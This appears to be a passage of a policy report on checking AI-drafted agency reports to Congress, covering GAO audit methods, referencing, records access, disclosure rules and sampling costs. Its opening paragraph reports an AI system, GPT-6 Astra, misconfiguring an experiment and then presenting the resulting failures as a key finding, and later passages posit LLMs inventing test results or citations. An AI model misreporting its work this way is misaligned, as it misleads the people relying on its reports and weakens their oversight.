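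One of the October tasks also shows why the data matter. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader with only the write-up could not have told that the finding was false, and a second LLM asked to summarize the write-up would probably have put the 22 percent near the top. Anyone with the experiment's settings could have traced the failures to the limit.

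If the program office chooses which logs to send, a model that compares them with the report is not checking it against independent evidence. The comparison can still catch honest mistakes. If an LLM made up a successful flight test in March, the office has no reason to hide the logs, and the test will not be in them. But an official who wants to conceal a failed test can leave out both the log and the paragraph about it. To catch that, the checker needs something the office did not select, such as the contractor's own records, payment data, the test range's schedule or an engineer willing to talk.

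Independent evidence therefore matters more than whether a person or a machine reads the report. If an LLM compares the report with the test range's own records and a person follows up on the mismatches, the committee has checked the report even if no one there reads all of it.

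## How the Government Accountability Office verifies what agencies say

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) already collects evidence for Congress that agencies did not select. It has a legal right to see agency records, and its auditors compare those records with other data, interviews and what they see on site visits. Before GAO publishes a report, an analyst from outside the audit team checks every line. GAO is the best working example of Congress's ability to check what agencies say, but its audits are slow and depend on agencies handing over their files.

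### An audit from request to follow-up

Most GAO audits start with Congress. GAO (2025) reported an average of about 630 requests and mandates a year. About half are mandates, which are instructions in a law or a committee report. Committee leaders make requests, and GAO treats a request from the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, the same as one from the chair. The minority can therefore get an audit even when the majority does not want to investigate a president of its own party.

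The law also lets the comptroller general, who heads GAO, evaluate a program without a request. But requests and mandates take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources, according to Brown, so GAO will rarely audit a program that nobody in Congress asks about.

The audit team turns the request into questions. In its 2022 audit of how the Defense Department handles the reports it must send to Congress, GAO asked what problems the process had and how far the department's planned reforms would fix them. To answer questions like these, auditors have to look for facts that an agency's own account may leave out.

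The team then gathers evidence. For the Defense audit, it reviewed the department's documents and also interviewed officials at 11 parts of the department, which together handled more than 80 percent of the reporting requirements. In the interviews, the team learned of a disagreement that the office in charge might not have mentioned. Officials at one part of the department said the office assigned more than 90 percent of requirements correctly, while officials at another said they contested between a quarter and half of the assignments they received.

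Auditors also check facts in person. In the podcast *GAO Stands Out in its Ability to Answer the Tough Questions* (2026), Lawrance Evans, who runs GAO's methods team, described a study of banks that started to foreclose on homes and then abandoned the process. GAO built its own database of these homes, and staff visited to confirm that the homes existed and were vacant.

Before GAO auditors rely on an agency's data, they have to decide whether the data are good enough to answer their question. A 2009 GAO guide describes three ways to check. Auditors can read the documentation and interview the people who manage the data, run electronic tests for problems such as missing or impossible values, and trace a sample of records to the source documents.

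Tracing data back to case files can change what the data seem to show. GAO once found people who appeared to have received unemployment benefits from two states at the same time. Some might have committed fraud, but others might have moved during the month or misunderstood the rules. Auditors read the files for a sample of these cases and used them to estimate how many were fraud.

GAO reports weaknesses in agency data. The Defense Department prints each report's estimated preparation cost on its cover. GAO found that these estimates left out the cost of department-wide review and delivery, and it passed on officials' warning against adding the estimates together. It also attributed its count of new reporting requirements to the department's own data.

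Near the end of an audit, GAO shares its facts with the agency, lets it comment on the draft and prints any formal response in the report. This catches some mistakes, mostly unfair criticisms, because the agency has little reason to point out failures that the auditors missed.

GAO's published reports include a section on methods, which answers a question that Evans said GAO asks at the end of every audit: "How do we know?" When GAO makes a recommendation, the U.S. Code requires the head of the agency to report in writing what the agency has done or plans to do about it. GAO says agencies and Congress typically carry out more than 70 percent of its recommendations. The two recommendations from the Defense audit are still open.

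### The evidence standard

Auditors at GAO and in inspectors general's offices follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, usually called the Yellow Book. Its central rule for evidence is that auditors must obtain "sufficient, appropriate evidence" to give a reasonable basis for their findings and conclusions. Sufficient refers to quantity, meaning enough evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Appropriate refers to quality, which has three parts:

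- Relevance: the evidence bears on the question the auditors are asking.
- Validity: it is a sound basis for measuring what they want to measure.
- Reliability: it is consistent, and someone can verify it.

A large amount of evidence does not make up for poor quality. If ten officials give an auditor the same delivery date but all got it from the same briefing, their statements are little better as evidence than one official's.

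The Yellow Book also explains which evidence auditors should generally trust more. What they observe or calculate themselves is better than what they learn indirectly, and original documents are better than copies. Evidence from a credible, unbiased third party is better than evidence from the agency under audit. In the missile example, the program manager's word that deliveries are on schedule would be weak evidence. The contractor's production records would be better, and a visit to the factory to count finished missiles would be better still.

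### How referencing works

GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact-Based Information* (2019) describes how the office guards against audit teams gathering good evidence but misstating it.

The team first links every sentence in the draft to the evidence that supports it, a step GAO calls indexing. Teams used to do this on paper, with binders of evidence and a marked-up draft, but now do it electronically.

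An analyst who did not work on the report then acts as the "referencer". This person opens each link, judges whether the evidence is credible and sufficient, and approves or rejects each sentence.

Suppose a draft audit of the missile program includes the sentence "Eleven of twelve flight tests met their objectives." The team would link it to the twelve test logs. The referencer would count the successes and check whether "objectives" means the same thing in the sentence as in the logs. If an LLM had made up a successful flight test in March, the referencer would find no log to support it. This check would also have caught the nonexistent references in the commission's "Make America Healthy Again" report.

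Referencing, like sentence-by-sentence grading of AI summaries, is weak at catching omissions such as the fourteen-month delay. Auditors have to either ask about the schedule at the start or catch the omission in the further reviews of each draft.

The reviewers in this system have three advantages over an aide checking an AI summary. They have the evidence attached to each sentence, they had no part in writing the draft, and they must record a verdict on every line instead of skimming for something odd. GAO reviews its quality controls every year, and every three years a team of foreign auditors examines its work, including how well the indexers and referencers did their jobs. But researchers do not appear to have tested referencers the way they have tested pilots and radiologists, by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

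### The right to see agency records

GAO's method depends on access that most researchers and journalists do not have. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their activities and finances, and lets GAO inspect their records. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, GAO can take three steps:

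1. It sends the head of the agency a written request, who then has 20 days to describe the record and explain why the agency is withholding it.
2. If GAO still cannot inspect the record, it can report the refusal to the president, the White House budget office, the attorney general, the agency and Congress.
3. Twenty days after that report, it can sue in federal court in Washington. If the court orders the agency to produce the record, it can punish disobedience as contempt.

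GAO can also subpoena records from a company or person outside the government if a law or an agreement gives it access to those records. In the missile case, it could subpoena the contractor's own schedule even if the program office would rather not share it.

The law bars GAO from suing or issuing a subpoena for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another law specifically exempts. The president or the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which GAO audits, can also block a suit by certifying that the record falls under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that releasing it could substantially impair the government's operations.

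In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of the task force that drew up the administration's energy policy. Its lawyers argued in *Plaintiff's Consolidated Reply in Support of His Motion for Summary Judgment* that Congress had properly given GAO the power to sue for records. A federal judge dismissed the case that December, ruling that the comptroller general had not suffered the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law that confirmed GAO's authority to obtain records, including by suing, and told courts to recognize it. Because the injury requirement comes from the Constitution, a judge could still dismiss a new case.

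### When agencies refuse

Refusals became more common after President Trump returned to office in 2025. That spring the comptroller general, Gene Dodaro, said only three agencies had so far provided the information GAO needed for its investigations of withheld funds, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unresponsive in 39 federal watchdog investigations*. In May, OMB's general counsel told GAO that OMB would cooperate only when this did not impede the president's agenda, Government Executive (2025) reported.

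A year later, GAO's leaders told employees that the agency faced "significant access issues", according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). They named OMB, the departments of Housing, Commerce and Education, and the Small Business Administration. Some agencies claimed that GAO lacked authority because the request came from a ranking member, who in 2026 was a Democrat. This argument is weak because the comptroller general can evaluate a program without any request. But even an agency whose legal argument is wrong can delay until the committee loses interest.

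GAO's audits of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting project, show how much its verification depends on access to agency records. At the Treasury, GAO compared documents on DOGE's access to federal payment systems with 14 security controls and made six recommendations to fix weaknesses. The bureau that runs the systems agreed with three and took no position on the others. In a separate review of six agencies, GAO could not establish how much access DOGE had or whether it had followed security rules, and two of the agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). GAO also asked 25 agencies for records on DOGE staff. Nine supplied them, six said they had no such staff, and ten did not provide them or did so too late, MeriTalk reported.

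When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would not cooperate for much of 2025, GAO's auditors searched court filings, official notices and press releases. They still had their training and their referencing process, but only about the same evidence as any member of the public.

GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". GAO does not track how many audits run into access problems, so outsiders cannot check her statement. Access problems predate Trump. GAO complained in 2024 that the Biden administration's Education Department regularly delayed providing information, and members of Congress had to intervene. In a later audit of how a senator's hold on military promotions had affected the armed forces, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian defense leaders GAO approached would talk to its auditors.

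GAO's leaders have told staff to consider narrowing their requests, keep track of deadlines and ask supervisors or members of Congress to press the agency. Asking members of Congress is probably the strongest option, because Congress can issue its own subpoenas and cut an agency's funding, but it works only if the members in charge want the answer.

GAO also needs a head who is willing to pursue a reluctant agency. A congressional commission recommends candidates for comptroller general, the president nominates one for a 15-year term, and the Senate confirms the choice. The previous commission spent more than a year on its search. In November 2026, members had 24 hours to suggest candidates, and top Democrats called the process a "sham" (Heckman 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*).

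### GAO's own use of AI

GAO now has to apply its evidence standard to its own AI tools. Under GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, a person must review AI-generated content that informs an audit before anyone uses it, the content must rest on verifiable sources, and GAO must disclose it. The strategy does not explain whether readers of a published report will see that disclosure. It also states that AI cannot replace first-hand evidence and direct observation.

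The list of AI uses that GAO published in March 2026 is modest. Most of the tools sort, search or summarize documents.

| Stage | Uses |
|---|---|
| In operation | Searching audits of organizations that receive federal grants; grouping public comments by theme; extracting data from documents; finding GAO's mandates in legislation; summarizing an employee survey |
| Late prototype | A generative AI tool for GAO staff |
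| Early prototype | Matching GAO's work to members' interests; tracking the effects of recommendations |
| Concept | Drawing themes from text such as survey answers; answering staff's technology and policy questions |

The mandate-finding tool searches legislation for any provision ordering GAO to do a study, summarizes the context and points out possible duplicates. This task suits an LLM well because a lawyer can check each result against the bill in a minute or two. A missed mandate is harder to notice, but the committee that wrote it would probably ask about it eventually.

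GAO also plans a framework for tracking data provenance. Whenever an AI system informs its published findings or recommendations, GAO would require a record of the data sources, the steps that transformed the data, and any outside company's system involved. An outsider who doubted an AI-assisted finding could then, at least in principle, ask GAO to trace it back to the original files.

The framework does not exist yet. Of the five parts of its strategy, GAO rated its data and infrastructure work "foundational", the lowest of three levels, which it describes as exploratory. It rated the other four "developing", the middle level. GAO also has not yet updated the data reliability checks in its standard audit process to cover AI-generated data.

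That update matters for audits of agencies as well as for GAO's own tools. Auditors often support a claim by finding the same claim in a second document. If a program office used the same LLM and the same files to write a status update and its annual report to Congress, the two would agree, but the second would add almost no evidence. Auditors will need to know how an agency produced its documents before they count them as separate evidence.

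AI-generated text can carry a disclosure even if nobody has reviewed it. In the web version of Brown's April budget testimony, the descriptions of several figures for readers who cannot see them consist only of the word "Diagram" and a note that AI-generated content may be incorrect. Office software probably added this text automatically, and nobody seems to have replaced it with a useful description.

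### What GAO's results show

GAO counted $62.7 billion in financial benefits from its work in fiscal 2025, or about $68 for every dollar it spent, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. These benefits were savings and extra revenue after agencies or Congress acted on GAO's recommendations. GAO also recorded 1,295 improvements that it could not measure in dollars, such as new pedestrian safety tests for cars.

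Four cases make up about two-thirds of the total savings. Better fraud controls on pandemic disaster loans saved $16.6 billion, a change in Medicaid policy $15.7 billion, faster cleanup of radioactive waste in South Carolina $5 billion, and changes to a classified defense program $4 billion. Outsiders cannot check the last case. GAO had recommended the Medicaid change since 2002, but the health department didn't change its policy until 2022, so some benefits arrive long after the audits that led to them.

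GAO estimates the total itself, and some agencies might have made the same changes without an audit. The total shows that agencies find GAO's work credible enough to act on, which is indirect evidence that its checking works. The headline measures in the annual report do not include a direct test, such as how often outside reviewers judged a GAO finding to be wrong.

Individual audits give better evidence of what checking adds. In 2012 federal regulators began requiring public companies to disclose whether their products might contain minerals from war zones, especially in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Companies learned more about their suppliers, but GAO's economists compared data on fighting, mineral prices and local conditions and found that the rule had not reduced the violence and might have increased it, because armed groups moved to seize gold mines. Even an accurate report from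 the regulator on how many companies had complied could have missed this.

GAO's audits are too slow for many hearings. The Defense Department audit took from April 2021 to February 2022, and the one on military promotions took about as long. A committee with a hearing next week has to rely on audits that GAO has already finished.

GAO covers only a small share of what agencies do. It issued 671 products in fiscal 2025 with the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff, or about 5.3 staff-years for each. At that rate, auditing the subject of each of the Defense Department's 1,429 new reporting requirements would take about 7,600 staff-years, more than twice what GAO's entire staff works in a year. This estimate is rough, because GAO's staff do other work, such as deciding contract disputes, and its products range from short testimonies to long audits. Checking the statements in a finished report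 would take much less work than a full audit, provided the agency handed over the evidence behind them.

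## Staffing and verification safeguards, with their costs

About two dozen people could check a sample of the claims in every report that Congress newly requires from the Pentagon in a year. This would cost roughly $5.5 million, and the department would have to let them see its files. Agencies could make the checking easier by disclosing how they drafted each report and showing where each claim came from, and Congress could reduce the work by requiring fewer reports. Nobody has tested most of these safeguards on reports to Congress, so the evidence for them comes mainly from audit practice and experiments on other kinds of checking.

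### Disclosing AI drafting

A committee cannot single out AI-drafted reports for closer review unless it knows which ones they are. In June 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed a disclosure rule as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require any defense official who gives Congress a report or briefing to disclose whether generative AI helped prepare it and, if so, how. This comes closer to a general rule than the House's bill on the SBA. Jacobs submitted the amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor, so a vote was not guaranteed.

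The REAL Act, from Bill Foster (D-IL) and Pete Sessions (R-TX), would require disclosure when federal officials publish content that generative AI created or altered. As of February 2026, it had not moved past introduction, according to a list of AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026). The bill's labels and audits would cost money and might discourage employees from using AI at all, according to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki.

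A bigger problem is that labels become uninformative once every report has one. An office that used a chatbot to fix commas and an office that had it write forty pages would both have to say they used AI. Jacobs's requirement to explain how the office used AI partly solves this. A useful explanation would name the model, list the files the office gave it, and identify who compared the draft with those files.

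The Pentagon could cheaply disclose which of its reports were drafted with AI. GAO's 2022 audit found that the Pentagon's tracking system has an electronic card for each reporting requirement, with the due date and legal citation, and that offices upload their finished reports there. Adding a field to the card for AI drafting would produce a list of these reports. Disclosure would help a committee decide what to check, though it would not correct errors.

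### An official who answers for accuracy

In addition to signing the cover letter, agencies could name an official who has access to the files and have that person state what they checked, for example every date, cost and test result.

Accountability reduced errors among students in experiments but not among airline pilots, so the evidence for it is mixed. Green warns that a rule like this can also shift blame to a junior employee who had no time to do the job. The agency should therefore name the manager who decides how many hours staff spend on checking. That manager would also need a standard to apply, and agencies could adopt one similar to the fact-verification standard for AI output that GAO lists among the key policies behind its AI strategy.

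### Keeping drafting records

If a report describes a flight test that never happened, an investigator will want to know whether the model made it up, an employee typed it in or a source file contained it. The investigator could usually tell from the prompts, the source files and the successive drafts.

The National Archives has told agencies to keep AI use and its results as records when they rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. But each agency decides whether a chatbot session is a federal record or a personal convenience. Although a report to Congress is plainly official business, an office could keep the final text and treat the session that produced it as a personal convenience.

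In October 2026 Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked the White House how it retains AI inputs and outputs. They were responding to press reports that President Trump had spent hours consulting the chatbot Grok. Their letter concerns presidential records, which come under a different law from those of agencies, but the same question applies to an agency's drafting records.

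Employees may write less candid prompts if Congress can read them, and agencies will probably argue that drafts are internal deliberations. A narrower rule would require agencies to keep the records but let an inspector general or GAO examine them only after someone suspects an error. Storage would cost little, because an agency's own AI platform could save the sessions automatically.

### A table of sources and the public portal

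GAO's referencers can check a draft line by line because each sentence comes with its evidence. An agency could similarly give Congress a table listing each factual claim, the document that supports it, and the relevant page or row, along with the underlying data where secrecy rules allow. Outsiders caught the invented references in the White House's health report because they could look them up, and a table would let readers check the claims in other reports the same way.

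Congress has already created a place to publish such tables. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defense law, ordered GPO to run a free public portal for mandated reports. For each report, the portal must include the statute that requires it, a searchable copy and the letter that came with it. The public must be able to download the whole collection at once. GPO must also list, as far as practicable, the reports that agencies sent late or not at all. The law's text appears under the U.S. Code chapter *Access to Federal Electronic Information*.

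According to GPO (2024), an agency has 60 days to send a report to GPO, which then has another 30 to publish it, so an outsider may first see an error three months after the committee received the report.

After a report reaches the portal, the agency cannot change its substance without consulting the committees concerned and getting Congress to enact a joint resolution. An agency therefore could not quietly replace a faulty report the way the White House did in 2025, unless it called the changes technical or claimed to have posted the original by mistake.

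Agencies could include the table in the report under existing law. In their implementation guidance, Young and Halpern (2023), the directors of the White House budget office and GPO, ruled out embedded files, so an agency cannot put a spreadsheet inside a PDF, but it can print the table as an appendix. A committee could ask for such a table whenever it writes a reporting requirement.

The portal's largest gap is defense reports. The law excludes any report that a statute requires an agency to send to the Armed Services, Appropriations, foreign affairs or intelligence committees of either chamber. A statute ordering the missile report would probably name the Armed Services committees, so the report might never appear in the portal for a retired engineer to check for errors. The committee would have to receive the table for such reports directly. In a 2018 law, Congress had already told the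 Defense Department to study a public collection of its unclassified reports, according to GAO.

Agencies also leave many reports off the portal. *Who is complying with the CMRA* (2026) matched the House Clerk's list against the portal's filings and found at least one filing for only 266 of 3,297 mandates, about 8 percent. The portal had 1,057 filings, but 395 matched nothing on the list, and several filings can answer the same mandate. Compliance is better than 8 percent because the CMRA exempts many reports. Still, under every reading that the project tried, most of the mandates that the law plausibly covers had no report on the portal. But the collection doubled between October 2024 and May, when GPO (2026) counted more than 1,000 reports.

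Preparing the table takes agencies time, though much less than AI saves them if Michael's figures are roughly right. An LLM could fill the table with false citations, but these are easier to catch than unsupported sentences because a checker need only open the cited document. Reviewers in the experiment by Irons and colleagues worked faster when they saw only the relevant passages.

### Repealing reports nobody uses

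First Branch Forecast points out that Congress has added to the number of unread reports by ordering so many that defense staff have to search legislation to find the new ones.

Repealing reporting requirements is the only safeguard that saves money. Ending 100 reports that each take 200 hours to draft without AI would free 20,000 hours, or almost ten staff-years. If AI cuts drafting to five hours per report, the saving falls to 500 hours.

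Agencies should not decide alone which reports to end, because they may choose the ones that embarrass them. A report can also become important after years of little interest. Congress could make each new reporting requirement expire after, say, five years unless a committee renews it, so that someone would have to identify who uses the report.

Congress first needs a reliable list of the reports it has ordered. The portal project found at least 68 filings whose legal citation does not appear in the Clerk's list, including the Education Department's yearly *Condition of Education*. Four bodies, among them the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, have no entries. The project recommends building the list from the statutes.

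### Checking a random sample of claims

A committee can learn a good deal about a report without checking all of it. Suppose a fraction p of a report's claims are false, and a checker picks n claims at random and compares each with the agency's records. The chance that all n are true is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one false claim is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2 percent of the claims are false, checking 50 of them finds at least one false claim 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.98^50), and checking 149 finds at least one 95 percent of the time.

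| Share of claims that are false | Chance that 50 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Hours, at ten minutes a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 29 | 5 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 | 10 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 | 25 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 | 50 |

The 2 percent rate is an assumption, since no one has measured the real rate. The formula also assumes a very long report. If the missile report made 400 claims and eight were false, checking 124 claims would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one.

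But the formula assumes the checker recognizes every false claim. A checker who caught only three-quarters of them, about the rate in the Irons experiment, would need to check 199 claims instead of 149.

Checking 149 claims at ten minutes each takes about 25 hours. Doing this for all 1,429 reporting requirements that GAO counted would take about 35,500 hours. That would take 24 people, if each has 1,500 hours a year left after leave, training and meetings. Brown asked for $742.7 million to pay for 3,190 positions at GAO in fiscal 2027, or about $233,000 each, so the checkers would cost about $5.5 million a year, or 0.6 percent of the total budget GAO requested.

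The ten-minute assumption affects the estimate most. If a good source table cut the time to five minutes, the job would take 12 people and about $2.8 million. If checkers needed half an hour because they had to hunt for each log, it would take 71 people and $16.5 million. The number of reports is also uncertain, because the 1,429 figure includes briefings and leaves out recurring reports that Congress ordered in earlier years.

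An agency could run the same check on its own drafts. On Michael's figures, it would still save 170 of the 200 hours.

Checking a sample of the report's claims does not reveal omissions, such as the fourteen-month delay. Auditors look for omissions by working from the records to the report. For example, a checker could pick 20 entries from the missile's test log and delivery schedule and see whether the report covers them. The checker must be able to tell a serious omission from a reasonable one, and the agency must hand over the whole log.

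### Sampling reports by risk

Checking every report equally would waste effort on routine notices. A cheaper plan would select the 60 riskiest of the 1,429 reports, based on how much money depends on the report, whether AI drafted it, whether outsiders can see the evidence and whether last year's edition had errors. Checkers would test 149 claims in each of these, then 50 claims in each of 240 reports drawn at random from the rest. The plan would take about 3,500 hours a year, the work of 2.3 people, and cost roughly $540,000 a year.

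The cheaper plan would catch fewer careless reports. An ordinary report would have an 18 percent chance of being selected each year, and 50 checks would expose a 2 percent error rate 64 percent of the time. A report with that error rate would therefore have about an 11 percent chance of being caught in any one year and about a 45 percent chance over five yearly editions.

The random part still matters because agencies would otherwise learn which reports nobody checks. It would also give Congress its first measured error rate for these reports and, if agencies disclosed which ones were AI-drafted, let Congress compare those with the rest.

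### Who should do the checking

Whoever does random checks needs a right to the agency's files. A committee's own staff can ask an agency for records, but GAO has a statutory right to them and has trained referencers. A chair or ranking member could request a first round of spot audits by letter. A statutory mandate would rank above a letter, because GAO gives mandates its highest priority.

Congress has used GAO this way before. The defense law that created the portal also required GAO to report every six months for two years on how quickly the Defense Department responds to GAO's drafts. GAO found that the department took an average of 54 days to review drafts for sensitive information and 74 days for security reviews, though the deadline was 30 days. A spot audit that took a week could wait more than two months for clearance. GAO could probably brief committee staff who have security clearances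 before it publishes. It already does small jobs outside full audits, and in fiscal 2025 it provided technical assistance, such as briefings and data analysis, more than 640 times.

GAO's staff is shrinking, so any new mandate would take staff from other work. Assigning two or three people to check reports would be a small loss, and agencies that refuse to cooperate would be a bigger problem. GAO could list every refusal in its results so that the committee would know which reports GAO could not check.

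A checking desk could take phone calls from aides who need to know by tomorrow whether one sentence is true, a need that spot audits would not meet. The closest existing proposal is the National Academy of Public Administration's 2019 recommendation for a single place where staff could get help from all of Congress's information sources. First Branch Forecast suggests that a reformed CRS could fill that role, with its analysts vetting AI answers before they go out.

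CRS already works to short deadlines. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that when there is no time for a fully cited memo, CRS asks what the member most urgently needs to know and sends that. CRS also keeps requests confidential. But it cannot sue an agency for records as GAO can, so CRS is better suited to questions that public documents can answer, and GAO to those that need agency files.

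A five-person desk would cost about $1.2 million a year at GAO's average cost per employee. If each question took one person an hour, the desk could answer 7,500 a year. Nobody knows whether aides would call, so a trial with one or two committees should come first.

### What CRS and the Library of Congress have asked for

CRS wants a recurring $1.6 million for more specialized, confidential models and for five data scientists and AI developers, FedScoop reported in June 2026. The Library of Congress asked for an extra $5.4 million for a central AI platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The platform would run models that analyze legislative data for CRS and would help organize the Library's collections. House appropriators left the platform out of the year-end spending bill they released in December.

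The $1.6 million could instead pay for almost seven checkers at GAO's average cost. They could test 149 claims in each of about 415 reports a year. Sampling all 1,429 reports would cost about as much as the Library's platform.

The two kinds of spending serve different purposes. CRS's developers would mostly increase reading capacity, for instance by helping clear the backlog of bill summaries. Training a model on legislative data would teach it about bills but not about the missile's test logs. CRS's request is still reasonable. Donfried told the House committee that training such a model depends on money for the Library's platform, so CRS is starting with the smaller tool that finds bills headed for a floor vote, which is sensible given CRS's test results.

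First Branch Forecast favors spending on simpler things first. Some CRS reports and committee reports are still not online, and AI tools cannot search reports that have not been scanned. Digitizing all the committee reports will take at least four more years.

### Specialists, technologists and a new OTA

A checker can tell whether the report matches the log, but someone on the committee still has to know that a test against an evasive target matters more than the other eleven tests, and ask for the results. One specialist for each of the House's 20 standing committees would cost about $4.7 million a year at GAO's average cost per employee, though committee staff may cost more or less. House committees could afford this if the December spending bill passed.

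Research on legislatures supports using professional staff as a check on the executive, but none of it shows what one more specialist would achieve. A committee chair who doesn't want to investigate could also leave the specialist idle, though giving the minority party its share of the posts would reduce that problem. Steil's approach of having offices build their own AI tools costs far less than hiring specialists, but those tools work only on documents the office already has.

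A rebuilt Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would help Congress more with judging technologies than with checking individual reports. It could question whether a missile design would work, as Ashton Carter did with space weapons. Cost estimates range from $6 million, which the House once approved to restart the office, to about $100 million a year for a full office.

### Models that compare reports with independent data

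The portal project is a small working example of software comparing two sets of official records. Its first method compared the legal citations in filings and mandates, used LLMs to settle close cases, and matched 22 percent of the filings to a mandate. The second method gave an LLM each filing and every mandate listed for that agency, and asked which mandate the filing answered. Ordinary software then checked the LLM's choice against citations, shared words and agency names. This method matched 62 percent of the filings.

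When the project asked LLMs to recall from memory which statute required a report, they were right in only one of eight checks, and the project banned the method. Its program for reading the Clerk's list also missed six pages that were printed at a different angle and contained 47 mandates, including every one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A model comparing a missile report with payment data could miss pages in the same way, making it appear that a payment was missing.

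Nobody has estimated the cost of access to the contractor and payment data that such a model would need, and agencies that resist GAO will probably resist providing that access too.

### A ranking by evidence and cost

Most of these measures can start without a law. A committee can use the instructions that accompany a spending or defense bill to call for disclosure, a named official and a source table. The Pentagon could add all three without waiting for a committee, as part of an update to its rules on assigning and managing reporting requirements. Its officials told GAO in September 2025 that the update was under way, but the new version had not appeared by February 2026.

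The ranking here is a judgment. It favors measures that work on evidence outside the report and cost little to try.

| Rank | Measure | What it needs | Rough yearly cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random checks by GAO, sampled by risk | A committee's request; a law to give it priority | $0.5 million, or $5.5 million for every new Pentagon requirement | Strong for the method, untested on mandated reports |
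| 2 | Source table with each report | Wording in the reporting requirement | Agency staff time | Good, from audits and one experiment |
| 3 | Disclosure of AI drafting | Committee instructions; a law for all agencies | Very little | Weak alone, useful for choosing samples |
| 4 | Repeal of unused reports | A law, or a committee decision for its own requests | A saving | Clear on cost, thin on oversight |
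| 5 | Drafting records | Agency practice or firmer Archives guidance | Very little | Untested |
| 6 | Named official | Agency practice | Very little, plus checking time | Mixed |
| 7 | Models with independent data | Practice, plus legal access to the data | Unknown | Early |
| 8 | Committee specialists | Committee budgets | $4.7 million for 20 | Moderate but indirect |
| 9 | Checking desk | Money and instructions in a spending bill | $1.2 million for five people | Untested |
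| 10 | Rebuilt OTA | Money and a new board | $6 million to $100 million | Thin for checking reports |

Anyone who thinks omissions do more harm than false statements would rank committee specialists higher, since specialists are most likely to notice what is missing. The first two measures depend on each other, because the checks could cost three times as much without source tables, and an agency would have little reason to fill in the tables carefully if there were no checks.
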